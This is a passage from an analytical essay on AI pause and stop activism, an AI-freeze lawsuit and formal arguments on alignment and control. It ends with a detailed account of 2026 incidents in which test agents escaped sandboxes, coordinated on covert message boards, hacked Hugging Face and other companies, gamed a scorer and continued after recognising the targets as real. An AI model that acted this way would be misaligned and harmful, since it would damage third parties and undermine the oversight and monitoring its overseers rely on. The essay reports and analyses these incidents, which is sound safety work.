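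- Phil Aroneanu, who founded Irreplaceable's education fund, wants one until the technology is "under control" and Americans have both a say and a stake in its future.

Congress could meet the first condition next year even if alignment is still unsolved. Aroneanu's condition requires both a solution to alignment and an economic settlement, so his freeze could last for decades.

Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, though only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable says it intends to build its base in 2026, put pressure on candidates in the 2028 election and have binding federal rules in place by 1 January 2030. If Kaufmyn was right in November 2025 that people might face extinction within one to three years, those rules would come too late. The schedule is much better suited to addressing layoffs and rising electricity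 bills.

Some critics doubt that the movement is as spontaneous as it looks. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week and has not disclosed its donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Protos suspects that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people fear extinction from AI, are using popular anger to get the regulations they want. The article is openly hostile, and most large campaigns pay staff. The campaign's funding also doesn't make a nurse's worry about her job a weaker reason. But it is fair to wonder whether the leaders would keep campaigning about jobs once they had won a slowdown.

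### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop the leading companies from developing more advanced AI. The four were Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its foundation, and two companies in Elon Musk's SpaceX Super Intelligence. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

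The plaintiffs rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition and lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unlawful under other rules. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, lists the public policies that the companies have allegedly violated: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

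Private plaintiffs can use section 17200 only if they have lost money or property themselves. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the four groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI.

The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

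- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Jobs and consent are missing from this list, although the plaintiffs raise both in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Aroneanu mentions work, schools and power bills, and Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative says that chatbots have pushed children towards suicide. The list is probably narrower because a judge can act against a public nuisance but has no obvious power to halt an industry for lacking public consent. If alignment were solved and the precautions applied, the plaintiffs would have little left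 to sue over, but Irreplaceable could still campaign for the public to have a say and a stake in AI.

The plaintiffs allege that AI companies don't know how to control their systems and have neglected precautions. They claim that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. They also call the systems "black boxes". As evidence of neglected precautions, they cite employees who resigned in protest at the lack of safety protocols, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. They combine the two allegations by claiming that the companies carry on despite knowing that they cannot control what they build. On this argument, the neglected precaution is stopping, and the plaintiffs do not have to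 show that anyone skipped a particular test.

Much of their evidence comes from executives' statements. They quote Sam Altman's remark from 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly". These statements show that the companies' leaders took the danger seriously, but Amodei's figure is a guess. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. In July, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But a court could respond by ordering OpenAI to contain its agents better, which is much less than a freeze.

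Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate ban on each company developing or deploying any system more capable than its own best current model. The leader would therefore keep its lead, and Meta could not catch up if it was behind. PauseAI would instead set one limit for everyone, at about GPT-4's level. Under the injunction, people could keep using today's models. The order would partly address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because four of its main rivals would have to stop too, but Chinese laboratories would not.

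No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response. Meta declined to comment.

State governments have gone to court with narrower demands. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That would be a pause for one company, lasting until it knows how to align such models.

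By contrast, another lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. If a court accepted that theory, the coordinated pause that Trazzi wants could be illegal unless a government authorised it. This gives activists another reason to seek a law instead of a pact among companies.

### Larger numbers and a less definite demand

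Supporters of a broad coalition often cite the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign, as *Freeze AI!* does in The Nation. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the first local votes on her proposal, 59% of voters in districts that Ronald Reagan had carried approved it. A little over two years after she published it, about a million people marched in New York. Catholic bishops, retired admirals, unions and pacifists could all support the proposal because it was easy to understand and would have bound both sides.

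The comparison is encouraging about numbers but less so about results, because the two governments never adopted the freeze, although they later agreed to give up some of their missiles. Forsberg's supporters also shared a fear of nuclear war and agreed on what to do about it. Opponents of AI share a slogan, but some use it to make other demands. In Denver, the organiser John Henry Williams called for "a statewide moratorium" and rules for data centres. A moratorium in Colorado would not stop OpenAI from training its next model in another state. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "educators, not ed-tech", which schools could provide without a freeze.

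A government could take advantage of these differences. Suppose that of 100 protesters, 40 care most about jobs, 35 about data centres and 25 about extinction. The government could satisfy 75 of them by protecting some jobs and restricting data centres, without slowing frontier research much. The extinction campaigners would then lose the support they had gained from the other protesters.

A precise demand may prevent some of this. At Stop the AI Race's march in July 2026, people complained about rents, job cuts, environmental harm and extinction, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). But the organisers asked only for a conditional pause by every major laboratory, and a rule about data centres would clearly not meet that demand.

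Da Rui and Fournes have a practical reason to keep PauseAI from drifting into general opposition to AI. The group intends to say clearly when development should resume, but a coalition partner who objects to AI art or to AI in classrooms may not want it to resume even then. PauseAI still joins broad coalitions when it agrees with the wording. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

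## Is alignment unsolved or unsolvable?

Arguments over whether alignment is merely unsolved or can never be solved often run together three claims:

- Nobody has solved alignment yet.
- No general procedure can verify whether any given AI system is safe.
- Any AGI that sustains itself without people must end in human extinction.

Few researchers dispute that alignment is unsolved, and that is enough to argue for a pause. No procedure can judge the safety of every system, but somebody might still build a particular system and prove that it is safe. Only the claim that AGI would inevitably cause extinction would by itself justify a permanent ban. Stop AI bases its proposal to governments on a different claim, that no experiment can show AGI will stay safe forever. But Remmelt Ellen, one of Stop AI's organisers, has also argued that extinction would be inevitable.

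PauseAI has moved closer to the view that alignment is unsolvable, without adopting it. The group writes in *Into the endgame* that people will "very clearly not solve" alignment before AI passes a point of no return, "if it can ever be solved at all". It tells empirical alignment researchers to quit immediately and asks funders to pay for work on a treaty instead. The claim about alignment is mainly about timing, so it supports a pause. But PauseAI's pause would end once people know how to build AI safely, so somebody would have to resume the research after development stopped.

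### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that none has.

Suppose a company sells a checker that can read any program and always answers correctly whether it is safe, meaning that it will never launch a missile. A sceptic then writes a program called Contrary, which does the following:

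1. Run the checker on Contrary's own text.
2. If the checker answers "safe", launch the missile.
3. If the checker answers "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

Contrary launches the missile if the checker labels it safe and does nothing if the checker labels it unsafe. The checker is wrong either way, so the company cannot have what it claims to sell. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually halt.

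Anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can prove that it will never launch a missile. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to procedures that must judge all programs. A checker could approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It would reject Contrary and many harmless programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one. Compilers for strictly typed languages are already cautious in this way, refusing some programs that would have run correctly.

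Anyone who wants provably safe AI therefore has to design it so that its safety can be proved. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; later version in Scientific Reports, 2025) argues that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that developers could build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. This assumes that somebody has found suitable operations and can state precisely what "aligned" means. The paper also recommends designing AI systems so that they always halt.

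Neither assumption holds for today's frontier models. Developers train billions of numbers rather than assembling the models from proven parts, and nobody can prove much about the result. A precise definition is also hard to find, because a rule like "never harm people" is vaguer than "never launch a missile". Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI do not first define control. They propose defining it by the "setting and getting of goals".

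Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. One could in principle run a program until it either halted or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But a memory of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since nobody can try everything a real system might do, a proof about it has to use how the system is built.

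### Whether a controller must be as complex as the AI

People who think control is impossible also cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. It concerns steering a system while it runs, whereas Rice's theorem concerns judging a program from its text. Conant and Ashby argued that the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state of the system in the same way. They called such a regulator a model because its responses form a kind of map of the system.

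Ashby's law of requisite variety is a related result. Suppose 100 different disturbances might occur, and any given response would produce a different outcome for each one. A regulator with only 10 responses must use at least one of them for 10 or more disturbances, so at least 10 different outcomes remain possible. Some people conclude from this law that anything able to keep an AGI safe would have to be as complex as the AGI itself.

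That doesn't follow. A thermostat can keep a house warm just by turning the heating on and off, even though the air has an astronomical number of possible states, because the position of each molecule doesn't matter. If all 10 remaining outcomes in the example are acceptable, the regulator has succeeded. Conant and Ashby also counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome predictable, even if nobody wanted that outcome, so a regulator that reliably killed everyone could count as good. Finally, their theorem describes the best possible regulator, whereas a safety system only has to be good enough.

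The theorem is more worrying if people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions and an AI could push the world out of that range in a vast number of ways. Ellen thinks both are true, but he has to show this separately from the theorem.

### Yampolskiy and the recent formal results

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected dozens of results from different fields that might limit how far people can control AGI. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He thinks researchers have worked in the wrong order. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project description on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with his remark that computer scientists usually check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it.

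This is a reasonable complaint about how funders have spent their money. But people have built most technologies without proof that they could be controlled, so the lack of such a proof for AGI is not evidence that control is impossible. A stronger version of the argument would require builders to show that AGI can be controlled, but that is close to PauseAI's demand and supports only a conditional pause.

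In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider draws on Yampolskiy and others to argue that complete control of a superintelligence, meaning the ability to predict all of its actions and make it obey safety requirements in every possible scenario, is unattainable. One of the arguments comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, who in 2021 imagined an AI that can run any program and has the power to harm people. If the AI is told to run program P and then harm people, it will harm them only if P eventually halts. Always predicting whether the AI will cause harm would therefore require solving Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

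Their proof assumes an AI that might run any program and a safeguard that judges every case correctly. A developer can restrict what the AI runs and accept a safeguard that sometimes blocks harmless actions. Safety also doesn't require predicting everything an AI will do. An engineer can't predict which floors people will choose in a lift, but she can prove that the lift will never move with its doors open.

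Another of Haider's arguments is harder to avoid because it applies even to an AI that acts only on proofs. Suppose such an AI, Deep Thought 1, is deciding whether to build a more capable successor, Deep Thought 2, which will also act only when it has proved that an action is good. To trust the successor, Deep Thought 1 would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove this about itself, let alone about a stronger system. Deep Thought 1 therefore can't approve the successor on these general grounds. It might still prove something narrower, such as that the successor cannot switch off a particular safeguard, but this would be less reassuring.

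Haider's paper recommends giving up on perfect containment and putting the money into monitoring, human oversight and methods with a small error rate. It does not conclude that governments should ban AGI. StopAI would reject that advice because it demands certainty, and no theorem can determine how much risk is acceptable.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that no universal alignment technique exists, because there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that no technique on a list aligns perfectly. Its formula is ε(A_i(π\*)) > 0 for every i, where A_i is the i-th technique, π\* is that policy and ε is the alignment error that remains. A company could tolerate this, because it needs a technique that works on the policy it is training, and because an error above zero might still be tiny.

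A related theorem in the same paper describes a policy that misbehaves on certain inputs, chosen by a function whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. Removing this hidden trigger without the key would take an exponentially large circuit, provided that the removal method must be efficient and must leave the policy almost as complex as before. This could be a real problem if a saboteur had planted the trigger, but a developer who suspected one could give up some capability or train a new model from scratch. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces triggers this well hidden.

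The recent result that comes closest to StopAI's view is *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). It concludes that no verifier of AGI can have all three of these qualities:

- It is never wrong when it calls a system safe.
- It approves every system that is safe.
- It finishes in a reasonable time.

If the AGI's environment is unlimited, the result follows from the theorems of Rice and Gödel. For finite environments in general, the paper uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite worlds. In a particular bounded environment, a check is possible but may take far too long in the worst case.

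The paper adds that even if somebody checks an AGI, no algorithm can show that the result still holds after the AGI changes itself. Appointing a second AGI as supervisor would not help, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on. The paper concludes that only narrow AI can be certified as permanently safe.

A regulator can avoid the three-way conflict by giving up the second quality and rejecting every system it cannot verify, including many safe ones. The point about self-change is more serious, since an AGI might learn all the time. But "no algorithm" again means none that works for every possible change. Developers could forbid an AGI to change itself, inspect it after each change, or allow only changes that come with a proof. The paper calls a system "narrow" if its behaviour has stopped evolving in the relevant sense, so an AI that could do all of a scientist's work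 but could not change itself would apparently count as narrow. Someone could accept the whole result and still want to build that AI. Competition would make limits on self-change harder to maintain, because a company that let its AI learn freely might overtake one that didn't.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. It argues that perfect alignment is the wrong goal because there is no single set of human values to align an AI with. It also argues that general intelligence requires autonomy, self-motivation and lifelong learning, which always bring a capacity for dangerous behaviour. People have the same capacity, and societies survive by limiting what any one person can do. Such limits would offer little protection against a superintelligence that could outwit everyone who tried to impose them, but they would be relevant to weaker systems.

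### Landry and Ellen's argument that extinction is inevitable

None of these results implies that AGI will kill anyone. Ellen's argument is meant to show that it must. He credits all of its technical content to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher. They define AGI as machinery that learns across many domains and needs no people to operate it, maintain it or make its parts. The argument then has five steps:

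1. The machinery maintains itself. Its parts wear out, so it has to make new ones, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories as well as computers.
2. Its code and parts vary as it learns and rebuilds itself. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last and spread, so these variants become more common.
3. Machines and people need different surroundings. Silicon has to be heated above 1,400 °C to melt, and chips run best when they are very cold, while people need something close to room temperature. Selection therefore favours surroundings in which people cannot live.
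4. No control system can prevent this. It would have to detect the machinery's effects on the world, predict where they lead, compare them with what people need and correct them. The world is too complex for it to track more than a small part of these effects, and variants whose harm it fails to detect are the ones that survive.
5. The machinery no longer depends on human workers. A chip factory that killed too many of them would have to close, because others would refuse to work there. Once machines do all the work, this check disappears.

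Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material the AI is made of. Unlike the process behind the more familiar worry, in which an AI seeks power as a means to some goal, it requires no intent. Ellen gives the example of small dinosaurs, which had no motive for growing the projections that became feathers. Landry estimates that selection among machines would cause extinction throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen puts the risk of human extinction above 99% over a long enough period.

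Under this definition, an AI that outperformed people at all mental work but ran on chips made by human workers would not be AGI, so the argument's fifth step would not apply to it. StopAI wants to ban that AI too. To justify this, Ellen needs the further premise that such an AI would lead to fully self-sufficient machinery. That is plausible if companies keep automating factories, but governments could also try to stop the automation at that point.

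The argument also seems to require both ignorance and knowledge of the future. Ellen writes that nobody can make a sound model of how self-modifying machinery will affect the world, so nobody can prove that it will stay safe. If so, it is hard to see how he can know that it will kill everyone. His best answer would be that people can often predict a trend without knowing the details. For example, we can predict that a gas will spread through a room without following each molecule, because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are spread out. Ellen would similarly have to show that nearly all the possible futures of self-sufficient machinery are lethal. The difference in temperature requirements makes some lethal futures easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that they greatly outnumber the others.

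### Objections and Ellen's replies

A commenter on Ellen's post about the barricade asked why failures should build up until everyone is dead. Semiconductor factories are highly automated, yet their failures don't build up this way because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that these factories depend on human workers and a human economy, which force them to be reasonably harmless to people. This is a good reply, and it explains why he considers dependence on workers so important, but it shows only that one safeguard would be gone. He still has to show that no designed safeguard could replace it.

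Much depends on what kind of error needs correcting. Computers are very good at detecting accidental changes to their code. If an AI attaches a 256-bit checksum to each copy of itself, the chance that a random change goes unnoticed is roughly 1 in 2^256, or about 10^-77, so selection would have almost no accidental variants to act on. Ellen answers that each kind of correction works at only one level. Checksums catch damaged data but not a virus that was copied intact, and virus scanners don't detect that a neural network has learned something harmful. He is right that checksums don't help against harmful learning, but an AI that wanted to keep people alive could look for such errors itself, and he would need a reason to think that its search must fail.

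Another commenter suggested dividing power among several AIs, so that if one went wrong the others could overpower it. Suppose there are nine, each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and people are in danger only if at least five go wrong in the same year. The yearly chance of that is about 126 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^4, or one in 80 million. Ellen objected to the comparison with a democracy, because the citizens of a democracy are humans with similar needs. The AIs would also share needs with one another, but not with us. This objection amounts to denying that the failures would be independent. If a common cause had only a one-in-a-million chance each year of making all nine go wrong, that would still be about 80 times more likely than five independent failures. Dividing power therefore protects well against independent failures but poorly against a cause that affects all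 the AIs.

The commenter who raised the factories also doubted that an argument from evolution could justify 99% confidence. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a similar argument about natural selection among AIs, but he thinks people could resist this selection by carefully designing AIs' motivations, constraining their actions and creating institutions that reward cooperation. Respected scientists, including Malthus early on, have often got evolutionary arguments wrong. Ellen agreed that such arguments need extra care.

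If all five steps of the argument must hold, and someone is 90% sure of each given the ones before it, she should be only 0.9^5, or 59%, sure of the conclusion by this route. To be 99% sure, she would need to be about 99.8% sure of each step. A 59% chance of extinction would still be an excellent reason not to build AGI, so Ellen can argue for stopping without being 99% sure, but he needs to be close to that to rule out ever starting again.

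In the comments on Ellen's essay *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one reader found the ecological picture valuable but denied that it showed any logical impossibility. The reader suggested that the machines might move to other parts of the solar system or live in symbiosis with people. Ellen replied that a whole population of machines would not agree to leave, since those that stayed could use the Earth's resources, and that past symbiosis between living things is a poor guide to relations between living things and machines.

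The reader then asked why there are still cows in India. Most Hindus have not eaten them for many generations, which is an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself without being forced to. Ellen dismissed the example because cows are not self-sufficient learning machinery. Another commenter gave a better answer, that sacred cows help poor families who own no grazing land, so the restraint may benefit the people who practice it. If so, the example does not show that restraint can last when it goes against one's own interests, which is what people would need from the machines.

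The reader concluded that Ellen had at best argued for "practical unsolvability". Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development now. He is right, but this narrower claim weakens the case for a permanent ban, because better methods may eventually solve the problem.

### Christiano's dismissal and the claim to a proof

The most damaging criticism came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who read an overview essay in which Landry claims we can already be certain that no present or future method could align AGI. Christiano wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery", although he allowed that this might be a blind spot of scientists. He said he would welcome an argument for impossibility but could not find one in the essay. He called its references to the halting problem and Rice's theorem "at best an allegory".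 He also pointed out that people consider it acceptable to have a child, even though the long-term effects are just as hard to analyse.

Ellen complained that Christiano had judged this after only a light reading and was applying a double standard. Christiano had written that it "feels to me like it should be possible" to avoid serious misalignment, and nobody had asked him for a proof. A user called Slider also thought the demand for rigour was one-sided. As for the child, Ellen replied that a child needs the same surroundings as other people, whereas AGI would not.

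Ellen has a point about the double standard, because hardly any of the optimism in the field rests on proof either. But Landry was claiming certainty about all future research, which needs far more support than Christiano's hunch about what research might achieve. Christiano's light reading is a reason not to treat his verdict as a refutation, but Landry and Ellen still have to explain the argument in a form that others can check.

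A later commenter repeated the charge of crankery and accused Ellen of claiming a full mathematical proof. Ellen answered, "I have never claimed that there is a mathematical proof." He says Landry worked through the matter in his own formal analytical notation, and that the two now write "formal reasoning" because readers take "proof" to mean a mathematical one. Landry's essay did refer to "our proof", so readers had some reason to be confused.

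### The unfinished work with Anders Sandberg

Ellen answered the charge of crankery by saying that Anders Sandberg, a well-known researcher on the long-term future, was helping to put part of the argument into mathematics. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* invites people to join this work and admits that nobody has yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves AGI uncontainable. Ellen and Landry needed eight hours of conversation to explain the model to Sandberg.

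Hashiness measures how thoroughly a function mixes information. If an AI outputs strings of zeros and ones, and every string that starts with 0 is safe while every string that starts with 1 is lethal, a controller has to read only the first digit. But in a hash function, which programmers use to scramble data, changing one digit of the input changes about half the digits of the result. If the effects of an AI's outputs were scrambled like this, safe and lethal outputs would be thoroughly mixed, and a controller simpler than the AI could not tell them apart.

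Sandberg wants to study how much control is possible between these extremes. The thesis, as he describes it, is that no mechanism can guarantee aligned behaviour, because the resources needed become unattainable as the behaviour gets more complex and abstract. Whether a theorem about such functions would apply to AGI depends on how scrambled the effects of its actions are. Weather is quite scrambled in this sense, while bridges are predictable because engineers design them to be. One of Ellen's critics expected the collaboration to produce respectable mathematics similar to Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, but with premises too strong to reveal much about AI.

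The organisers advertised the project in the autumn of 2024 and planned to have at least one draft paper by April 2025, but no paper seems to have appeared. The planned theorem would have covered only uncontainability, and the organisers left for later work the claim that AGI must drift towards human extinction.

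## Is the danger missing knowledge or neglected precautions?

No theorem settles whether people will learn to make advanced AI safe, so this section looks at systems that have already gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both have published long accounts of how this happened.

The adoption gap explains a harm if the company could have prevented it by applying every precaution it knew of. In that case, a regulator might have prevented the harm without halting development. The knowledge gap remains, even after the company has corrected its mistakes, if nobody can tell whether the same precautions would work on a much more capable model. That uncertainty matters more to PauseAI and StopAI because they mainly fear systems that do not exist yet.

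### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

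The agents could still reach a server that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another and, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to get onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and copying some private data and code.

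The agents spent days hacking, but the attack did not improve any of their scores. Most of them had already worked out the right answer from public information about the test. Their messages show that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found the answer, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then took part. One called it "arguably unauthorized". A few refused, including one that described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical".

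METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had three investigators at OpenAI for only six days. They had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it points this out, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls. Its counts are therefore good estimates rather than exact figures.

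### Monitors that OpenAI had but did not run

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- Late May: An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advise that they do not need to stop it.
- 4 July: The agents' activity crashes the package server. OpenAI takes the server offline the next day and later rebuilds it.
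- 7 July: The hacking tests resume. By the next day agents have built a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: Another alert leads to the investigation that uncovers the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realise its significance.

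OpenAI also had a precaution that might have stopped the attack. AI monitors already read the chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts) of most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI did not run the monitors on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, giving the models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT made them over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym.

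These are OpenAI's own claims, and METR's inquiry did not cover them. OpenAI also improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. Seven agents could do far less than 700, but a single agent started the main message board.

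Neglected precautions explain the July attack itself better than missing knowledge does. OpenAI knew of warning signs and had a monitor it wasn't using. A rule requiring it to run the monitor and stop suspicious tests would probably have prevented the breach. The company has since adopted such a rule, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

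OpenAI's failure looks more like ordinary carelessness and poor communication between teams than the recklessness Kaufmyn alleges. The evidence here doesn't show that the company knowingly accepted the danger, and it had little to gain in the race by not using a monitor it had already paid for. Failures of this kind are common in large organisations, and inspectors are often good at finding them.

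### How training rewarded the cheating

The precautions would have caught the agents cheating, but they don't explain why the agents cheated. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Sometimes a model earns the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Similarly, a teacher who marks only the final answers can end up rewarding pupils who copy.

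OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a program during training without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the full reward for a correct answer, so training reinforced what it had done. Attempts to probe computer systems in this way became more frequent during a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI found these trends only when it searched its records after the attack.

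OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models. It patches most of the cases it finds, but its training runs include so many tasks that it struggles to ensure each can be solved as intended. It also wants models to find clever shortcuts, so it cannot penalise every unexpected solution.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to exceed what they were allowed to do. Removing impossible tasks is a known precaution, but METR points out that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a software weakness can be exploited. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which would be a better solution if it works reliably.

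This is the weak form of the knowledge gap. Researchers have a fair idea of why models cheat, but they cannot yet train a highly capable model and be sure that it won't. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to investigate what drove the worst ones and how training produced it. If only OpenAI's models misbehaved, better management there might be enough. Since every major company has had incidents, the incidents probably share a cause, though that cause could be either haste or the training method.

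### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. A wider search in August found a fourth incident.

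| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four runs and continued in each after recognising that the company was real. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database. |
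| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026. |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It was attributing them mainly to neglected precautions. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, had made sure the sandbox was sealed, and neither was watching the runs closely enough to notice. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

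The record on detection is poor. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then disclosed had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company had not started looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

After studying the models more closely, Anthropic changed its explanation in a later assessment, attributing the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company regrets its earlier confidence about what the models believed, because it had relied on what they wrote about their beliefs.

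The strongest evidence comes from tests in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it attacked about as readily as before and stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unmistakable. If it had attacked only because it wrongly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made more difference.

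Anthropic also built a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. This is progress, but software that attacked strangers in 30% of comparable situations would still need other safeguards before release. Anthropic warns that the result may not carry over to the real world, partly because whenever the newer models did harm, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

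The company could not find a single root cause. It did find that biased reasoning has become less common in its released models and that more alignment training reduces it. However, its tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

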